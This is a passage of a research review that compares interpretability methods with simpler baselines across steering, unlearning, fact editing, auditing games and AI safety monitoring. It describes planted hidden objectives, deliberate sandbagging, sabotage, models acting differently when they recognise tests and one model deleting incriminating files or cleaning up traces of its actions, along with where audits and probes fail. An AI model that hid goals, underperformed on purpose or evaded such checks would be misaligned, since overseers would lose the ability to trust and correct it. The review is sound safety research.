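| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as autoencoder steering on average. Its lead was larger on the bigger model, where prompting scored much higher than it had on the smaller one, while autoencoder steering scored about the same. This suggests that prompting is harder to beat on more capable models, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

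A word-counting method with no access to the network scored 0.914 on the detection task. A language model wrote the examples under instructions to include the concept, so particular words often revealed the answer. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the concept inside the network.

The methods also rank differently on detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. A direction that detects a concept is often poor at producing it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same tool to find concepts in a model and adjust them.

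Wu and colleagues accept that the autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were poorly described. A language model wrote the descriptions, which tended to be about particular words and to miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tested a better way to describe the features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched features with tags by checking which features were active in which posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the steering scores were about level with LoRA's score in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

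This is good evidence that the original descriptions were at fault, and Jørgensen and Hansen rightly call it a partial rebuttal. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders now perform as well as fine-tuning. The LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new ones, apparently because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too if they had rerun it on those. They also kept only tags that matched a feature well, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept and may find that no feature fits it.

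They object that prompting is arguably an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow prompts. The objection matters for judging how well someone has understood the network, but not to a developer who wants to change the model's behavior. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research, where it can confirm that a description is correct.

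### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy used sparse autoencoders to try to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their baseline was RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text and tries to preserve them on ordinary text. To succeed, the autoencoder method had to remove as much of the hazardous knowledge as RMU without doing more damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

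The researchers used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They kept only those that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which practically rules out lucky guesses. They began with one feature that responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. When they set it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model gave a particular wrong answer with the same confidence.

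Setting the feature to zero had no effect, which is odd, because removing it should have made some difference if it carried the knowledge. Pushing it far below zero adds something to the activations that the model would not normally produce, and this may simply disrupt the answer.

Farrell and colleagues then used 10 or more features at once on Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but seemed to do less harm to its ability to predict ordinary web text. The team concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of using them would have to improve a great deal. RMU was an imperfect standard, though. After RMU, an earlier Gemma model chose option A for 62% of the questions, which looks more like a problem with answering multiple-choice questions than a loss of knowledge.

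The researchers also ran a control that more studies could use. They still used the encoder to detect when a concept was present, but pushed the activations along the direction of a random feature instead of the concept's own. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge, so the specific direction mattered. On the earlier Gemma model, the random direction worked just as well, apparently because the method detected a biology question and then disrupted the model regardless of the direction used.

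Three later papers report better results:

- March 2025: *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes how the features are forced to new values and reports that harmless knowledge survives better than under RMU or the method of Farrell and colleagues.
- April 2025: *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that its "dynamic guardrails" beat methods that retrain the weights, on hazardous knowledge in both biology and cybersecurity. They also need less computation and are less sensitive to small changes in their settings.
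- September 2026: *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses autoencoder features to detect the unwanted knowledge while the model runs, and developers can trace a false alarm to a few features.

These papers reverse the original conclusion on the benchmark, but they also change what "removing knowledge" means, because all three methods act while the model runs. As Farrell and colleagues point out about their own method, the weights still contain the knowledge, so this kind of unlearning protects only models that people use through a company's servers. Anyone who has the weights can switch it off. A method that detects a topic and then interferes is close to a content filter, so the natural comparison is with an ordinary probe that blocks the request. Even if such a probe were slightly more accurate, the autoencoder might still be worth using, because an engineer could trace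 its false alarms and see what to fix.

### Editing facts

Researchers had met a similar problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. In February 2022, Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model stores its facts. For example, GPT completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". They found that the activations that mattered most to such answers were in the middle layers. They concluded that the facts were stored there and tested this by changing the facts.

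Their editing method, ROME, treats a layer's table of weights *W* as a memory, in which a key *k* for the subject retrieves a value *Wk* for what the model knows about it. To install a new fact, ROME finds a value *v* that would lead to the new answer and changes the weights so that the old key retrieves it. In its simplest form, the change is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The published method uses a more careful version that disturbs other facts less. It worked about as well as other editing methods on a standard test. Its changes also held for reworded prompts and largely did not affect other subjects.

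Many studies checked their claims about where a model stores facts by editing the model there, and a successful edit seemed to confirm the location. But a successful edit in one place doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger, that the edit has to be made in that place, or that no other place would be better. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., January 2023) tested the inference directly and found that edits could work better in layers other than those the search had picked out. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later cited this finding as a reason to try edits throughout a different kind of model instead of relying on the search.

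The formula helps explain how this can happen. It forces a layer to produce the value *v* for the key *k*, whatever the layer did before, so the old fact need not have been stored there. A successful edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, which is true of many layers.

ROME was a useful tool, even though the explanation that inspired it was at best incomplete. This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument that practical success proves understanding. It is a weaker counterexample to Sam Marks's version, which requires a method to beat the alternatives, because ROME only matched them on the standard test. A better test of the explanation would have been to predict in advance which layers could be edited successfully. Hase and colleagues in effect ran that test, and the explanation's predictions were poor.

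### Keeping a model from learning a cue

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and their colleagues published in 2025, is among the more promising results for methods that use internals. It removes the directions of an unwanted concept from the activations during training. For one such direction *d*, of length 1, it replaces each list of activations *x* with:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*

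This removes the component of *x* along *d*. The model can't reduce its errors by relying on that direction, so training pushes it towards another way of getting the answers right. The method kept models from learning the unwanted cue.

The usual baseline is weak here, though not because the researchers neglected it. SHIFT was compared with deleting a few words, but deletion doesn't help when the cue is a general tendency that runs through every example. A developer who can write new examples without the cue should still try that first, since it needs no access to the model's internals. The interpretability method also depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept among the candidate directions. If they choose the wrong direction, or miss others that also carry the concept, the model can still learn the cue.

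### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (June 2025), Peng and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They distinguish tasks that act on a known concept from tasks that discover unknown ones. Probing, steering and unlearning are of the first kind, because someone names the concept beforehand. The second kind includes finding an unsuspected bias in a model or a pattern in medical data that predicts an illness. They argue that the negative results all come from the first kind and shouldn't discourage anyone from using autoencoders for the second.

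The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence. Harmful intent, the *AxBench* concepts and hazardous biology were all known in advance, and anyone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train something simpler. The question-mark feature, however, revealed a problem that nobody at Google DeepMind had been looking for. Autoencoders have also helped researchers generate hypotheses about collections of text.

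But this distinction is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Goodfire reports that autoencoders helped to detect personal information, which is a known concept, and the later unlearning papers also report success with known concepts. Simpler methods can also discover things. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an autoencoder feature for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have given them the same clue.

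Kantamneni and colleagues still see a possible advantage for autoencoders. A classifier combines everything that predicts the label into one direction, so the most important cue may hide the others, whereas an autoencoder can list many cues separately. Public websites also provide descriptions of the features, which saves work. These are good reasons to try an autoencoder when exploring unfamiliar data, but they don't show that it discovers more than other methods would. Showing that requires comparison with a baseline, just as it does for detection.

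Discovery can also miss concepts, a risk that matters less when the concept is already known. A developer who tests a probe that detects harmful requests can count how many it misses. Someone who reads through a list of features can't count what it leaves out, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that the list may be incomplete. An auditor who finds no feature for a hidden goal has therefore learned fairly little about whether the model has one.

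### Concepts without labelled examples

All of these comparisons needed labelled data to score the results, and most also used it to train the simpler methods. Defenders of autoencoders can fairly say that this favours the simpler methods, because an autoencoder learns its features without labels.

The objection that simpler methods need labelled examples is weaker than it first appears. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders gave no average advantage even with as few as two training examples. Labels are also very cheap for a concept that someone can describe. Wu and colleagues had a language model write examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples they used for a concept cost less than one US cent. Prompting needs no labelled examples. On *AxBench*'s detection task, a language model prompted to judge whether the concept was present scored 0.929, while the autoencoder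 without labels scored 0.695.

The remaining case is a concept that nobody can name, or that a reader can't recognise in the text, as with deception. A language model can easily write stories about lying, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect the topic of lying rather than whether a model is lying. Honest and deceptive answers can look alike, so neither prompting a judge nor counting words would separate them. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. That comparison needed examples that researchers already knew to be deceptive, and future models may deceive people in ways that such examples don't cover.

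The studies also tested particular autoencoders on fairly small models, mostly versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion or 9 billion weights, so they can't show how a much better autoencoder would perform. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that even a complete list of the concepts a model uses might give only a mild advantage over a linear probe. They suggest testing this on small models trained to play board games, where researchers know the true features.

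Smith and colleagues are similarly cautious about any single result, since a given task may suit autoencoders badly. But they worry that so much research had produced so few successes by March 2025. One of the clearer successes was a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which switching off autoencoder features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for searching text). Smith and colleagues regard that task as somewhat contrived, because a regular expression is an easy concept for an autoencoder to isolate. They argue that if autoencoders were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they outperform the baselines.

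## Tests on models with a deliberately planted flaw

An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually can't name it in advance or collect examples of it. To test auditing methods, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, called a model organism, and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can tell whether the investigators found it, missed it or reported something that isn't there. They can't score an audit of a commercial model this way because nobody has a complete list of its flaws.

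Typically, one team chooses a flaw, trains it into a model and checks that the model shows it. The team may also train the model not to admit the flaw, since a simple question might otherwise expose it. The investigators then receive the model, a set of tools and a time limit. If the organisers change only the tools, they can measure how much access to the model's internals helps.

Stephen Casper and colleagues ran an earlier version of the test on image classifiers in 2023. They planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a classifier give a particular wrong answer, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers.

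### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to keep its objective secret. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective rather than a few habits.

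Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't isolate the benefit of white-box methods, and the data may have mattered more than the weights. Google DeepMind points out that a small fraction of the dataset was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search", meaning a search for documents by their meaning.

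A developer has its own training data and should search it. But the search worked here because somebody had written documents describing the objective. A goal that a model picked up by accident might not appear in any document, so Google DeepMind's team doubts that the approach would work on a real case. The team still calls the study great work and lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Only four teams played the game, and each could combine several tools, so the results can't show how much the autoencoders added to a search of the data.

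### Auditing agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes using AI agents as investigators instead. Researchers can start many agents from the same point, with and without a given tool, and compare how often they succeed.

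One agent played the hidden-objective game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In an example Anthropic published, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Working alone, the agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They report that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. These results are better evidence for white-box methods than the human game because they come from repeated trials, but they don't remove the doubt about the suspicious documents.

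Another agent relied only on hundreds of conversations with a model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read many transcripts that merely looked concerning. The planted behaviours differed from the hidden objective, so the two success rates don't show which kind of tool is better. Anthropic also developed its investigator on the same game used for the test, which may have inflated the results.

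In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the methods that Anthropic uses to audit models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result supports only the claim that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

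### AuditBench

Because a single model organism may happen to suit one tool, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for *AuditBench* from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations that showed it, and in others by training on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

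The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most trials it had one other tool. At the end of each trial it made ten guesses about the flaw, and the trial counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran 16 trials for every combination of model and tool, more than 11,000 in all.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the three best tools, all black-box, it succeeded 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of the time. In each, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran the suspect model on them and returned the results to the agent. The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering vector, an activation oracle (which describes activations in words) and the logit lens, which shows what words a model's intermediate activations would produce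 if the network stopped there. Their effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admitting it | Average change in success from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

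A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the agent. For example, a steering vector for honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have. The agent then investigated these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. On the hardest type (the last row of the table), no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

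White-box tools made a large difference in some cases, though not on average. One behaviour was a bias against regulating AI, which the models showed only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 trials with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found it in 14 trials with the activation oracle and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured researchers from Anthropic, but with one black-box tool the agent found this favouritism in almost every trial.

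Part of the reason may be that most of the white-box tools examined the model's activations on 50 general questions. If a behaviour appears only when the user claims to work for Anthropic, the activations on other questions may contain no sign of it. A method that reads activations can find only what the model is computing at the time, so an auditor still has to ask questions relevant to the behaviour.

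The comparison was also not quite a fair fight in Marks's sense. Without the second language model, the black-box tools did no better than chat, with success rates of about 35%, so the agent's improvement came from the extra help. The white-box tools had no second model to vary the questions, although Sheshadri and colleagues did filter the white-box results to remove noise. They acknowledge that how a tool is packaged matters as much as the technique behind it. A fairer test would give both kinds of tool similar help from a second model.

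The agent often failed to make use of helpful evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. It also misread black-box evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations directly described its growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make more of such clues, so the poor results are partly due to the agent's limitations.

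### Deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with human investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests of ability. A secret password restored their full performance, which proved they had the ability. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning.

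A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests. In phase one, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In phase two, it had another 80 and could also train the models. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about both underperforming models, be at most 50% suspicious of each harmless one, and have clear evidence for its accusations.

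| Model | Truth | Suspicion in phase one | Suspicion in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, which is worse than expected from random guessing. After phase one, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperforming models.

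Black-box methods failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, while the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many of the tests, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions. But the harmless habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team had no good way to tell when to trust them. Like the agent in *AuditBench*, the team had useful evidence from the model's internals but couldn't use it.

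The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question. This restored full performance in both underperforming models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at detecting it. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Yew, or on Oak with the hacking puzzles, where later analysis suggests it would have worked. The method requires access to a model's weights but does not explain them, and it belongs with standard machine learning in Google DeepMind's classification.

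After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes trained specifically to detect underperformance. Both showed promise, but Taylor and colleagues caution that success by people who already know the answer is weak evidence that they could have found it without knowing. The study also had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too small a sample to estimate how often any method works.

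### Recovering hidden knowledge

In a simpler kind of test, an investigator tries to extract one fact that a model has learned but doesn't state. Usually, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used the logit lens on such a model. While the model wrote hints about "smile" without using the word, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, so the researchers looked for the secret at layer 32.

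In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods more systematically. They gave an auditor information from inside the model, either words read from its activations or descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and measured how often the auditor guessed the secret. Both kinds helped more than seeing only the model's inputs and outputs. The more elaborate tool was again less useful, as the feature descriptions helped less than the words did.

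When the auditor asked about the secret directly, however, the best black-box methods worked better than white-box ones. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret internally, so the activations often contain no trace of it. Google DeepMind's team was pleasantly surprised by how well black-box methods did here, and says that prefill attacks were the best available way to extract secret knowledge.

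Cywiński and colleagues also found that the word-game model's training had biased its activations towards the secret, which made white-box methods unrealistically effective on it. A high score on such a model may therefore reflect how researchers planted the secret more than how well the method would find one that arose naturally.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Most white-box results are hard for investigators to use because they are long, noisy lists of words or features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An investigator can ask this oracle what the other model's goal is. In one demonstration, an oracle revealed that a model was playing the word game and that its secret word was "tree". Karvonen and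 colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could handle tasks quite different from those they were trained on, and that more varied training improved them further.

In *AuditBench*, oracles and one kind of steering were the strongest white-box tools, and each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. It is still unclear what information the oracles use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations, then answer from that text alone. For example, if a model has just written a hint about bark and leaves, an oracle that recovered the hint could guess "tree" from it, as any reader could, without detecting any hidden knowledge. The obvious control is to give the same question to a language model that sees only the text.

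Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and tests possible explanations by editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcripts. This could mean that the tools mostly recover what is already in the text, or that they work well only on planted flaws, and the comparison can't show which.

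### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that a flaw trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide the best evidence for it. They studied 33 model organisms, each of which had received further training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and the original it came from on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated:

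*δ* = average of (*x*′ − *x*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are the original and altered models' lists of activations at the same token. The researchers calculated *δ* separately for each of the first five tokens. When they translated *δ* into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the planted subject, even though the web text had nothing to do with it. When they added *δ* to the cake-baking model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

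They then gave this information to an investigating agent. With five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The agent with the information described the training in detail for 30% of the model organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without it. These are among the largest advantages for white-box methods in any of the tests, but Minder and colleagues present them mainly as a warning. They found little or no sign of such traces after the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The traces seem to come from training on many examples that all share one subject, which lets a model reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time.

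Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. One part unrelated text to ten parts planted material made a large difference. With equal amounts, the agent could on average identify no more than the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially one version of Llama, so a more realistic model organism may have a weaker flaw.

Planting a flaw artificially can help black-box methods too. In *AuditBench*, the most successful tool worked by having the suspect model continue raw text. It found the planted behaviour in more than 80% of trials when researchers had trained the model on documents, probably because the model then produced similar documents. The tool's advantage was much smaller on models trained on conversations. Testing on more realistic flaws would therefore not necessarily make either kind of method look better.

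Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might plan it openly in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the investigation and become harder to catch.

Defenders can reply that these are the only tests with a known answer. When a method finds nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether it missed the flaws or there were none. Google DeepMind's team calls model organisms far from perfect but good enough for useful research. Minder and colleagues also remain optimistic about them, provided that researchers make them more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying every tool on flaws planted in several ways, since nobody knows which way produces models most like future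 ones.

The reply justifies running the tests but not treating their success rates as the chance of catching a real hidden goal. If planted flaws are usually easier to find than real ones, a failure is more informative than a success. In that case, the poor results of sparse autoencoders in *AuditBench* deserve more weight than the successes on word-game models, although a better investigator might have done more with the same features.

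Most of these tests also barely penalise false alarms. The hidden-objective game had no harmless models in it, and the agent in *AuditBench* could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Before releasing a model, a company needs to know when it can trust an audit that finds nothing and when it can trust one that reports a flaw. Taylor and colleagues tested both by including harmless models with odd habits. They had given most of those models extra training, so the blue team couldn't win just by noticing traces of it. The blue team accused all three harmless models in these conditions.

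## Use on real models before and after release

Use on real models has no known answer to score against, unlike a test on a planted flaw. It does show that someone with a decision to make relied on the method, but not what would have happened without it. Most published accounts come from the company that built both the model and the tool, and few outsiders have the access needed to check them.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

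In the best-known case, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used steering to reduce the model's awareness that it was being tested. Google DeepMind reports that this raised the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's safety tests from 0% to about 8%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, shows that the figures apply more narrowly. The 0% means that the model misbehaved in none of 100 invented scenarios in which it works as a company's AI agent and has both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, it could delete evidence that its recommendations followed payments it had received. The model called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time. The researchers tried 14 vectors, and the highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%. Most of the other vectors produced rates of 1–5%, or no misbehaviour. Google DeepMind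 also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test, whereas Anthropic found no evidence that it was trying to fool anyone. Recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

Ten of the vectors were sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic compared each feature's strength on the test scenarios early in the model's later training with its strength in the finished model. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text were among those that had grown most. Anthropic made the other four vectors from pairs of prompts, by taking the difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing a test in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user.

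The researchers subtracted one of the vectors at every token while the model worked through a scenario. They chose the strength by trial and error, looking for a large effect that didn't garble the answers. Subtracting any one of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often.

### What the vectors removed

Because any strong interference with a model's activations might make it behave worse, the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength as a control. These reduced the model's talk of tests less, and none produced a misaligned action, which is good evidence that the direction mattered.

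The control doesn't answer Google DeepMind's question of whether the vectors represent something related to misbehaviour. For instance, the feature for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write "fraud". Suppressing this feature might make the model less alert to fraud whether or not it suspects a test, and suppressing a random feature wouldn't have that effect. The objection applies less to the vector derived from the pair of prompts about testing, because neither prompt mentions wrongdoing. Subtracting that vector led the model to delete incriminating files in one scenario. But the model didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

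The results on other tests help a little.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

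The vectors didn't increase financial crime, as they should have if they made the model worse in general, so the result fits Anthropic's explanation better. It also means that the 8% describes one set of scenarios and isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic had also trained the model on very similar scenarios, which may partly explain why it behaved well on them.

Anthropic also ran a check without steering, so the contents of the vectors could not have affected the result. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the features for fake and fictional content predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

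### What the audit added

Anthropic already knew from the model's answers that it often recognised tests. Anthropic could have discarded the answers that showed this and used only the rest, but that would have left fewer than 20 of the 100 scenarios. A model that misbehaved 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of behaving well in all of 20 scenarios (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The remaining answers therefore couldn't have distinguished a misbehaviour rate of 0% from one of 8%.

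More scenarios would have solved that problem. They wouldn't have helped with a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the unsteered model refused to delete them without mentioning a test, and steering against test awareness still changed its decision. The researchers found other signs of unspoken awareness in the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. They exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model:

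amplified score = new + *α*(new − old)

With *α* = 1, the amplified model called one scenario a test that the ordinary model had treated as real, and identified another as a test sooner than the ordinary model did. This method needs only the models' output scores, so the evidence for unspoken awareness doesn't rest entirely on activations.

The audit changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests, but it is much less clear that it changed what the company did with the model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and concluded from the white-box work that tests should be more realistic and that such audits should become standard. Even with test awareness suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the audit gave the company little reason to hold it back. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also says the results don't suggest that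 the model is secretly misaligned. A worse result might have delayed the release, but we can't tell from this case because the result was reassuring.

The one partial outside check came from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic concludes that training had made the model more likely to think about tests rather than better at spotting them. No outsider has checked the steering experiments, since repeating them would require access to the model's activations.

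### Anthropic's audits in 2026

Anthropic suppressed test awareness again when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic warned that internal and external analyses suggested the model could often tell a test from real use without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the audit, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much.

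By April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic was also using white-box methods to search a model's behavior during training. Its researchers chose autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They selected transcripts where a feature's strength was above its 99th percentile, grouped them and read them. The company had introduced this procedure with Claude Mythos Preview earlier that month and used it to find two cases in which the model had cleaned up traces of its actions.

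Poorly described features do less harm in this role than they did in *AxBench*, because a person reads each selected transcript before anyone draws a conclusion. But if a model misbehaves in a way that activates none of the chosen features, the researchers won't read that transcript.

It is still hard to say whether white-box work has affected a release. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, concludes that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. Such a conclusion draws on many kinds of evidence, and a reader can't tell whether it would have been different without the white-box work. The two cases in Mythos Preview are more specific. They would be strong evidence for the method if Anthropic had changed the training because of them and a search of the model's written reasoning would have missed them.

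Outsiders have scrutinized these audits mostly by reading what Anthropic publishes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company underestimated the model's awareness of being tested. It also objects that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe. Only someone with access to the model could settle the question about test awareness.

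### A cheap probe in front of an expensive classifier

The evidence on monitoring is easier to judge, because two companies have published costs and error rates for their probes. Anthropic blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons using "constitutional classifiers", language models it has fine-tuned to recognise such requests and the answers to them. The first published version refused 0.38% of real queries and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper system that relies on a linear probe.

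The probe reads the activations in every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. The model already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe can't refuse a request by itself. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well, and the system combines their scores:

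*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

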